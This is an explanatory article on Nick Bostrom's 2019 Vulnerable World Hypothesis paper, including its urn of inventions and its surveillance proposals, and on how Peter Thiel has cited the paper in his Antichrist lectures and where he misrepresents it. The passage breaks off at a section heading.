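# Peter Thiel's Critique of Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis as Totalitarian

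## What Bostrom's 2019 paper argues

In a 2019 paper, the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future invention may devastate civilization unless states gain much stronger powers to police individuals and to bind one another. Since 2022 Peter Thiel has cited the paper as a plan for a totalitarian world state. By his own account, Bostrom was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, lists among his influential books *Superintelligence* (2014), on how machines could become smarter than people, and *Deep Utopia* (2024), on what would be left for people to do if AI fixed everything. Thiel is an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir (Evangelicals Now, *The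 Antichrist?*, 2026). He also lectures on Christian prophecy and has given four talks about the Antichrist in Nashville (Smiley, *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, 2026).

### The urn and the easy bomb

The journal *Global Policy* published Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in November 2019. Its central image is an urn of balls, each representing a possible idea, discovery or invention. Of the many balls humanity has drawn, most were white, meaning beneficial, and others were some shade of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that ...". Bostrom credits this to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it, so if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

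To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a weapon from that idea required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Szilard could keep quiet, but his colleagues would go on publishing and soon find the method themselves. Explaining why they should stop would also spread it. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, some expelled students would guess the reason for the ban, spies and disgruntled staff would leak the secret, and physicists abroad would discover it independently.

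The government could try to remove the bomb's ingredients by outlawing glass and seizing batteries, but shards would remain scattered around for years, and in the meantime extortionists, nihilists and the curious would destroy many cities. Bostrom imagines police raiding homes, paying informants and executing people on the spot for possession. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until no one is left who can assemble a bomb.

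### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version runs roughly as follows. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless it has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That phrase is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

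1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a given illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems among states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
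3. **Diverse motives.** Very many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom uses "anarchic" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who use it to mean that there is no authority above states. He also means that states cannot fully control what individuals do. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder, and he thinks society can tolerate that failure only as long as a murderer cannot destroy a whole city.

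Bostrom also defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. The United Nations' *Ten key findings* (2019) put the population that year at 7.7 billion, so 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of humanity. World GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression and had mostly recovered within a few years.

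These losses are enormous but fall well short of extinction, and Bostrom chose that threshold deliberately. He also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, limited to existential risk (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). But he wants to know when the consequences of leaving the world order alone are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically, and he thinks a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war meets that test. He writes that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

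Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

The easy bomb is Bostrom's model for a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify. If they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and is beyond deterrence. In a population of 7.7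 billion, that is more than 7,700 people. Several hundred of them could devastate civilization if each destroyed a city, even if they had never met.

A Type-2a vulnerability does not require such people. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each nuclear superpower had weapons, notably on submarines, that would survive an attack and allow it to retaliate, and many strategists believe this kept the Cold War stable. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would have survived relatively unharmed, so each might have attacked because it feared that the other was afraid enough to attack first. In an endnote he gives a possible real case, a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead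 to someone more reckless.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the harm comes from many actors who each contribute a little. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the forecast of about three. No driver or factory owner could cause that alone, and each has an ordinary reason to keep emitting.

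A Type-0 vulnerability is a matter of bad luck. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists rate the chance as negligible, but physicists have miscalculated before. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert. About a decade earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it fortunate that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead of that one.

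### Four routes to stabilization

The hypothesis predicts devastation only while certain conditions hold, so removing any one of them would, in principle, make the world safe, which Bostrom calls stabilization. To do this, humanity could stop developing technology, change the distribution of people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern relations between states far more effectively.

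Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technology. He counts ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so a halt would end nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He considers this unrealistic and argues that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more open to restricting particular technologies. For instance, he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

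Such choices follow the general rule of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The rule can work even if every possible invention will arrive sooner or later, because a defense is more useful if it comes before the weapon than after. It requires some advance hint of which lines of research are dangerous. The urn in its simple form offers none, so Bostrom adds textures to the balls that correlate with their colors. The rule cannot help where attack keeps its advantage over defense indefinitely, or for a very long time.

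Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would do little to reduce the Type-1 risk. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. It might be one, a hundred or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, if the residual is 7,700 people and the number needed lies between 1 and 7,700, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of the residual's size. Halving the residual to 3,850 lowers that logarithm (to base 10) from about 3.89 to 3.59, so the risk falls by roughly 8 per cent. In the worst cases, one attacker is enough, and only a residual of zero would help.

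Better motives would do more against Type-2a vulnerabilities, where only a handful of governments matter. Two nuclear rivals who regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear even if a safe first strike were possible. Better motives are again unlikely to help much against Type-2b. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity into a slightly harmful act. Raising that threshold to 2 per cent would be a dramatic moral improvement, but it would prevent disaster only where the gain fell between the two figures.

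Bostrom also argues that some familiar precautions have limits. Censorship delays a discovery that others will make independently. Controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not deter people who do not mind being caught, and one cautious laboratory achieves little if less cautious ones follow.

The two remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing, his remedy for Type-1, as the capacity to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a gravely illegal act. Global governance is the capacity to make states cooperate even where they have strong incentives to defect, and it addresses Type-2a and much of Type-2b. Some dangers require both. If one malicious use of a biological agent could kill billions, a single state without adequate surveillance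 would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state that refused such surveillance on grounds of personal freedom, or because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that harbors pirates and terrorists.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter restatement published in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe define global governance in this sense as a world order with one decision-making entity. They say that a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a highly robust system of cooperation between states could each qualify, and they take no stand on which is best. Bostrom is blunter about the hegemon in the 2019 paper. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he writes, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution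 on everyone else in an emergency, and the means need not all be legitimate.

Bostrom concludes that the two capacities together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing. Type-0 vulnerabilities are the exception. By his definition, the actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, so better coordination by itself would not prevent their mistake. He concedes in an endnote that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions of this kind, or less.

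### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates policing of that quality with a vignette he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and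 human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

The names are deliberately satirical. Bostrom says in an endnote that he chose an Orwellian label to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. He also sketches milder variants, including one in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag.

Bostrom supposes that the cost of the Panopticon might fall to around US$140 per person per year, and says that monitoring the whole world would then take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives no breakdown of the $140. For 7.7 billion people it comes to about $1.08 trillion a year. The World Bank series *Gross Domestic Product for World*, published on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives world GDP in 2019 as $87.9 trillion at market exchange rates. On that measure the Panopticon would have cost about 1.2 per cent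 of GDP, and the price would have to fall to about $114 per person to bring it below 1 per cent. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives $133 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels between countries, and the share is then about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom does not say which measure he used, but the difference is too small to affect his argument that money may soon stop being the obstacle. He expects a net saving at $140 per person, because the system would nearly eliminate many crimes and, with them, much of the expense of courts and prisons.

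Political obstacles might also give way. Societies could move gradually toward full surveillance for the sake of convenience, or a disaster could frighten them into it. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In an endnote, he suggests that tagging a list of suspects might replace jailing them.

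### Why the capacity would have to come first

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight, because the measures needed to deal with it may take too long to put in place. Both superpowers lived for decades with an acknowledged danger of annihilation, but they managed only limited disarmament. They could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their warheads, which would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Treaties take time to explain, negotiate and put into effect, and a state that has agreed may change its mind before the last holdout joins. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build.

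The warning might be far shorter. A laboratory could publish a result, and days later a blogger seeking page views could explain how anyone might use it for mass murder, perhaps leaving only hours or days to respond. The machinery would have to exist already, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it largely unused.

Bostrom calls the danger of such a surveillance system "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building one carries a risk even if its builders don't intend to use it that way. He quotes a warning that cameras installed in homes for use only under warrant would be hard to remove and too powerful in the wrong hands. As a safeguard, he proposes "structured transparency", in which the system would operate only with permission from several independent parties and release only the information needed for a given decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier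 to a design that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice.

Bostrom's argument depends more on two further claims. The first is that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a cruder one begun in panic. This is a conjecture about politics, for which he offers no historical case. The second is that even if the project raised that risk on balance, the added danger "might be worth accepting" for protection against Type-1 threats. This is a value judgment, in which Bostrom treats totalitarianism as a grave harm that other harms can outweigh.

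### What the paper concedes and what it concludes

Bostrom says he will write "almost nothing" about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because readers know them well, and he warns against reading this as a sign that the drawbacks are weak. He does list several, including that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who knew that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. Global governance would create a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, that could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. He weighs these drawbacks against less crime, milder punishments, fewer wars and possibly more help for the world's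 poor. Bostrom and van der Merwe say of the whole program that "none of this seems very appealing".

Bostrom would start with much smaller measures, mostly in biotechnology. Authorities could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside laboratories, run background checks on staff in some labs and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely watched companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that private buyers would not own the machines. Governments could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and funders could ask whether a line of research would help bioterrorists. He also favors promoting protective work such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration. Bostrom adds that these measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps only temporarily, and that anyone able to influence policing or global governance as a whole should consider that fundamental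 changes to them may be the only general protection.

Bostrom formally concludes that these considerations give a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason is, but Bostrom attaches no number to that probability. The reason supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority abhors and the power to settle interstate disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. He expressly leaves open whether such powers would be desirable all things considered.

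## How Thiel uses the paper in the Antichrist argument

Thiel uses Bostrom's 2019 paper as evidence that educated people will accept a single state with power over everyone once technology has frightened them enough. In his telling, Christian prophecy warns against the same kind of state.

Thiel gave the fullest version of this argument on 8 October 2024, in a two-part interview with Peter Robinson of Stanford's Hoover Institution. In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist is the deceiver who rules before the end of the world. Thiel told Robinson that one can think of the Antichrist as a type, such as Nero or perhaps Napoleon; a system, such as communism; or a person, such as the last dictator of a one-world state, whom the 19th-century theologian John Henry Newman expected. For Thiel, all three share the ambition to rule the whole world. He also expects the Antichrist to imitate Christ and look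 like a great humanitarian, or even an effective altruist (a follower of the movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good). Thiel says he does not know how literally to take the biblical accounts, and most of his argument works without them.

### Fear after 1945

Thiel starts from an idea of his friend René Girard, a literary scholar and religious thinker who taught at Stanford. Girard read the apocalyptic passages of the Bible as a prediction of what people would do to one another, not as a threat of violence from God. In this view, human nature has not improved, weapons keep getting more powerful, and people no longer recognize any sacred limit on using them. Until 1945 the world seemed too big for anyone to destroy. Even the First World War, Thiel says, was "still somehow localized". Then governments built thousands of nuclear weapons.

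Thiel does not dismiss the newer fears either. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, he discussed nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage, and said "there's some truth to all of them". He leans toward the people who want to build AI, but he judged that the effective altruists were winning the argument in Silicon Valley because the technology has "a lot of dangerous corner cases" and nobody quite knows how it will work. He complains that people who campaign against one danger are not apocalyptic enough. The nuclear campaigners talk only about bombs, and the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg talks only about the climate. Thiel would like to put them all in a room and make them fight over which risks matter most.

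Thiel would then add a totalitarian world government to their list and treat it as a risk as big as any other. One reason is that it would be permanent: "Once you get a totalitarian one-world government, you can't reverse it." The other is that it is the unspoken remedy for everything else on the list, because stopping a dangerous technology everywhere requires someone to have worldwide power. The more seriously people take the other risks, the more attractive that power looks, and the less likely they are to count it as a risk.

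### The plot hole and the film that fills it

Thiel uses two novels from before the First World War to explain how fear could produce such a state. In Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist, published in 1900, a gifted man who believes in God but secretly prefers himself rises to power in a united Europe. In Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World*, written a few years later, a charismatic politician becomes President of Europe and then of the world. Thiel admires both books but finds the same "plot hole" in them, which is that neither author explains why anyone submits. The Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of, and people surrender their souls "for no apparent good reason whatsoever", as Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*.

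Thiel argues that a novelist writing after 1945 would have no such trouble, because the Antichrist could take power by "talking about Armageddon all the time". His example is *One World or None*, a 1946 short film that he attributes to nuclear scientists. According to Seen & Unseen, the film's thesis is that nations must unite in response to atomic warfare. Thiel's harsher summary is that either nuclear weapons are handed to a world government or the whole world blows up.

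Robinson showed a clip of the film and then read a passage, which he attributed to Bostrom's paper, on the need for effective global governance. Thiel replied, "it is the same." Thiel therefore sees Bostrom's paper as a modern version of a message that scientists were already spreading in 1946, one that now covers pandemics and AI as well as the bomb.

The promise that goes with the threat is "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians (5:3) that Thiel calls the slogan of the Antichrist. He does not object to either in itself, but he says that when the alternative is the destruction of all things, people will be far more willing to obey whoever promises peace and safety than they would have been in 1750. Attributing the phrase to the Antichrist is an interpretation, since in the verse an unnamed "they" speak of peace and security just before sudden destruction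 overtakes them. The blogger agoat4zazzie, in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, takes "they" to mean people who reject God. Thiel's political point does not depend on who speaks in the verse, because frightened people may well trade liberty for protection.

### A state with no outside

Thiel's main objection to a world state is that nothing would limit it. He cites Lord Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and adds, "There would be no outside left." He describes a world state as East Germany without the hope of escaping to the West, and wonders what its tax rates would be. Robinson points out that an American who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas or Florida. Nobody could leave a world government, so Thiel expects taxes would keep rising.

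He also distrusts large crowds. He says Enlightenment thinkers believed in the wisdom of crowds, whereas the Bible teaches their madness, and a world state would be the largest crowd possible, with nobody outside it to notice its mistakes.

Robinson asked about a gentler version, which he attributed to the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule. In this version, a very large government might be acceptable if it rested on Christian ethics and left each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel answered that this would not survive in practice. He said that once people treat climate change or the control of nuclear weapons as an absolute priority, the decisions must be made at the top, and the city of Palo Alto will have no say in them. He then returned to Bostrom, saying that "the Bostrom argument" requires extremely effective global policing as well as global government, and that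 the police would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

Thiel believes parts of this system already exist. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he told a San Francisco audience that tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions form an "Antichrist-like system". He complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money", and linked this to Revelation's prophecy that nobody will be able to buy or sell without the mark of the beast. These examples are much weaker than the keystroke monitoring. They show governments cooperating to follow money across borders, but those governments remain separate, compete with one another and can leave a treaty.

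### Why Thiel says to fear the Antichrist more

Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, "because no one's worried about it". In his view, newspapers discuss Armageddon every day and nobody finds it odd, but a person who mentions the Antichrist sounds very strange. He thinks people play down the fear of a world state because they are counting on one to save them from everything else.

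A danger's neglect can be a good reason to study it, since the first people to do so may learn a great deal, but it is not evidence that the danger is large or likely. Thiel doesn't estimate the danger's size or likelihood, and says existential risks in general are hard to measure because "we only have one world".

His other reason is that in the biblical accounts the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows, because the world state does not work. In Thiel's modern equivalent, a world communist government takes control and "somehow the AI still goes mad". People would have given up their freedom and been destroyed anyway.

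This is also why Thiel prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" instead of "One world or none?", though he considers them the same question. The film's wording allows only two options, and since nobody wants no world, everyone must choose one world. The religious wording makes both options sound terrible, which encourages people to look for a third. Thiel concedes that the religious wording "sounds crazier", but he finds it more hopeful.

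The third option Thiel has in mind does not involve giving up new technology. He accepts that some technologies are dangerous but says it is "even more dangerous not to do them". He argues that in a society with zero growth, one person can gain only what another loses, so people become nastier and politics becomes more autocratic and then more totalitarian. He associates this future with the Club of Rome, which warned of "limits to growth". If he is right, fear of technology could lead to tyranny through stagnation alone, even if nobody ever founded a world government. Thiel calls this an intuition, and he offered Robinson no historical case for it. It matters to him partly because he thinks stagnation has already begun. He sees little progress since the late 1960s outside computers, the internet and perhaps AI.

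### What holds the Antichrist back

Thiel needs to explain why no world state exists if fear has favored one since 1945. In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, something restrains the Antichrist until the appointed time. Theologians call this the katechon, a Greek word. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who became involved with the Nazis, made the idea part of his political theory. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

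Thiel told Cowen that from 1949 to 1989 the katechon, the force that restrains the Antichrist, was anti-communism. It was violent, hard to justify morally and "not really that Christian", but it united enough countries to stop communism from taking over the world. Thiel says anti-communism persisted after communism collapsed, and the first President Bush turned the alliance into a "new world order" that would govern everyone in its name. He concludes that whatever restrains the Antichrist comes to resemble the Antichrist. The good emperor Claudius held back Nero, but both were Roman emperors. Thunberg could likewise present herself as the katechon that holds back climate change.

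For that reason Thiel told Cowen he "wouldn't put too much weight on" the concept, and he does not treat any one country as a safe protector. Reason reports that in the San Francisco lectures Thiel called the American empire the natural candidate for both roles and "ground zero" both for a world state and for the fight against one.

### Citations of Bostrom from 2022 to 2025

Thiel is first known to have used the paper this way in his talk "The End of the Future". He gave it at an academic freedom conference on 4 November 2022, according to Stanford University's program. The most detailed record of his words about Bostrom is an undated, machine-made transcript. In it, the speaker refers to a blog post of April 2022 as coming from "April of this year", which fits the Stanford talk and rules out the similar one Thiel gave at the Oxford Union in January 2023.

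At Stanford, Thiel led up to Bostrom by describing his disappointment with the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had been involved with it in the 2000s, when it hoped to build a superhuman AI and make it friendly to people. By about 2015 he felt that its members had lost interest in building anything and had turned into Luddites. This seemed to him to be confirmed in April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, declared in a post that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI and should try to "die with slightly more dignity".

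Thiel then introduced Bostrom as an Oxford academic and said that such people are interesting because they have nothing to say. He called them "just mouthpieces", like the Mouth of Sauron, who speaks for the Dark Lord in *The Lord of the Rings*, and said they are useful because they reveal "exactly where the zeitgeist is". He read out Bostrom's four routes to stabilization as a list of things that must all be done. He joked that narrowing the range of human motives was hard to reconcile with the fashion for diversity, at least diversity of ideas. He said that global governance could not exempt even one island, because that would spoil the whole plan.

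The insult is part of Thiel's argument that a world state is coming. He asserted that Bostrom's paper expresses what the whole educated class already thinks, which would make it much stronger evidence than one philosopher's opinion. He did not cite any government, party or poll in favor of the four measures.

The Oxford Union address repeated much of this. In the partial transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel again tells the story of the Singularity Institute and reads from Yudkowsky's post. agoat4zazzie, who watched both talks and disliked both, reports that each ended with Bostrom's paper and then the Antichrist, but that Thiel explained where "peace and security" comes from only at Stanford. WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning* also describes Thiel quoting Bostrom on global governance and then turning to the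 New Testament. When asked at Oxford about war and progress, Thiel said he wanted a future that was "not dystopian, not Luddite, not accelerating towards Armageddon, or the totalitarian lockdown".

In his interview with Cowen in Miami on 21 February 2024, Thiel described the paper as "a short Bostrom essay from 2019 on how to stop all the AI risks". According to Thiel, Bostrom suggests changing the culture so that nobody has heterodox ideas, but says the world really needs effective global government and effective policing. Thiel added "global compute governance", meaning worldwide control of the computing power used for AI, and said the result sounded "at least as scary as the AI". In the Hoover interview that October, Robinson was the first to bring up the paper.

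Thiel's language became harsher in 2025. That autumn he gave four private lectures in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, and recordings leaked in October. In the first lecture, Reason reports, he said that the 21st-century Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In the second he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". At Stanford he had described Bostrom only as voicing the spirit of the age. The word "legionnaires" may not imply bad intent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel's legionnaires are naive and help to build institutions that someone worse will later take over. Lichtenberg gives Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples, but not Bostrom.

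### The First Things essays and the 2026 lectures

Thiel has also published the argument in two essays, written with his friend Sam Wolfe, in the religious magazine *First Things*. The first, *Voyages to the End of the World*, appeared in the November 2025 issue, and Farrow ranks it as the magazine's second most popular article of that year. It begins with *New Atlantis*, Francis Bacon's unfinished 1626 novella about Bensalem, an island that a secretive college of scientists appears to run. Thiel and Wolfe translate the island's name as "son of peace" or "son of safety", identify a courteous resident called Joabin as the Antichrist, and conclude that Bacon left out the last act, in which Bensalem conquers the world.

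Bacon's Antichrist uses science to conquer, while the one in Thiel's San Francisco lectures wants to abolish science. Thiel explains the difference by the era in which each appears. Lichtenberg reports that Thiel thinks the Antichrist might once have resembled a mad scientist like Dr. Strangelove, but does not in this century. In both versions the danger is a world state, though it comes about by different means.

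Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and by July he and Wolfe had published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in *First Things*. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and left hints about whom he suspected of being the Antichrist. Their candidate is Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian and former colleague of Benedict's at the University of Tübingen. Küng's "World Ethos" project sought a common ethic for all religions because he held that there can be no peace among nations without peace among religions. Thiel and Wolfe liken this to the Antichrist's "peace and safety" and sum up Küng's message as "No survival without Weltethos" (the project's German name), which has the same form as "One world or none". They also rely on the philosopher Robert Spaemann, a friend of Benedict's, whose description of Küng closely resembles Solovyov's description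 of the Antichrist's best-selling book on universal peace.

Küng is a weaker example than Bostrom because the project Thiel and Wolfe describe is a dialogue about ethics. It has no police, surveillance or government, so it has none of the powers that made a world state frightening in the Hoover interview. Lichtenberg reads the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator, but the essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and never mentions Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Thunberg.

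Thiel gave his most recent lecture series in Nashville, where he spoke for about six hours over four Monday evenings without identifying an Antichrist (Motycka, *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*). *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) dates the last two lectures to 12 and 19 October 2026. The targets that made headlines were much more powerful than Bostrom. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel accused former President Obama and the current pope of taking advantage of AI's unpopularity, and called regulation a step toward a "one world government".

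The second San Francisco lecture, in 2025, therefore appears to be the most recent time Thiel clearly named Bostrom. His argument never strictly needed the paper, because the 1946 film already contains both the threat and the remedy. But the film calls only for nations to unite. Thiel has relied on Bostrom for the claim that such a union must also watch every individual, and neither Küng nor the pope can replace him as a source for it.

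## Where Thiel's account matches the paper and where it does not

Thiel is right about the claim for which he most needs Bostrom. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom does hold that general protection against black balls requires both extremely effective policing of individuals and strong governance of states. Four of Thiel's statements come close to the text:

| Thiel's statement | Bostrom's text |
|---|---|
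| The answer to Armageddon is world government with extremely effective policing. | Stabilizing the world in general requires closing two "governance gaps", one in policing and one in relations between states. |
| Someone would have to monitor every keystroke. | In the High-tech Panopticon, the authorities could observe everything people type into their computers and everything on their screens. |
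| Not even one little island could be exempt. | If one malicious use of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. |
| People will accept a surveillance state if they are scared enough. | A danger that comes starkly into view could scare states into a crash program of universal surveillance. |

Bostrom goes further than Thiel's remark about keystrokes suggests. He notes that encryption and anonymity tools make it unclear whether states are gaining control over what people do online. The Panopticon would give states that control, because officers who can watch a person's hands and screen don't need to break encryption. Thiel imagines the monitoring as a way to stop people from programming AI, while Bostrom wants it to catch anyone preparing mass destruction.

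Bostrom also discusses "delinquent" states that put privacy first, a dominant superpower imposing the scheme, and accepting some added risk of totalitarianism. Thiel could have cited these passages but mentioned none of them in the Hoover Institution interview. They rule out reading Bostrom as wanting only voluntary cooperation among free states.

Thiel leaves out Bostrom's qualifications. On Conversations with Tyler, he summarized the paper as saying that "what you really need" is global government and policing. Bostrom says only that the world would need such powers for general protection if his hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

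Bostrom also wrote "governance", which does not have to mean a single world government. Thiel read that word out correctly at Stanford in 2022, but by 2024 he was saying "government". The change matters for Thiel's worry about taxes, because the power Bostrom argues for covers disputes that would otherwise end in devastation and "need not include" power to make states cooperate on other issues. Still, Bostrom mentions larger transfers to the world's poor as a possible side effect, so he does not assume such an institution would keep to its original task.

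### Four options become one program

Thiel's most misleading use of the text is in his Stanford talk, where he read out Bostrom's four routes to stabilization word for word but joined them into a "four-part program" and said that "you only need to do these four things". Bostrom presents them as possibilities to consider "theoretically", and he says restricting technology and changing people's motives hold "only limited promise". *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, an online discussion of the similar talk at Oxford, includes a complaint that the paper is "grossly misquoted" there, but no example.

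Bostrom treats policing and governance as substitutes for halting technology, because they would make it safe to keep inventing. Thiel presents all four measures as necessary, which would leave a world with no invention, little variety of motives, constant surveillance and no fully independent state. He came closer to the paper's structure in February 2024, when he mentioned changing the culture and "a few different ideas like this" to Cowen before describing government and policing as the real remedy.

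The paper does not support Thiel's 2025 charge, quoted by Reason, that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom calls giving up research in general a "non-starter" and counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In an endnote he describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", under which delaying technological progress is very harmful because people are dying of old age and suffering in ways that better technology could prevent.

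The charge has some basis in Bostrom's views on particular fields. He would discourage amateur genetic engineering. He tells researchers not to develop forms of geoengineering that would let any individual alter the climate, and to think twice before speeding up work on DNA synthesis machines. He also criticizes the ethos of science, which he describes as pulling every ball from the urn as fast as possible and showing it to everyone. Researchers in these fields might well conclude that Bostrom wants to stop their work, but slowing selected technologies is very different from stopping all science.

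Thiel also told the Stanford audience that the paper's answer to technological danger is "the precautionary principle", roughly the rule that people should avoid anything new until they have good evidence it is safe. But Bostrom calls extra caution a "weak and limited strategy", and he adds in an endnote that it is unclear whether people should be more cautious in general.

### Motives become opinions

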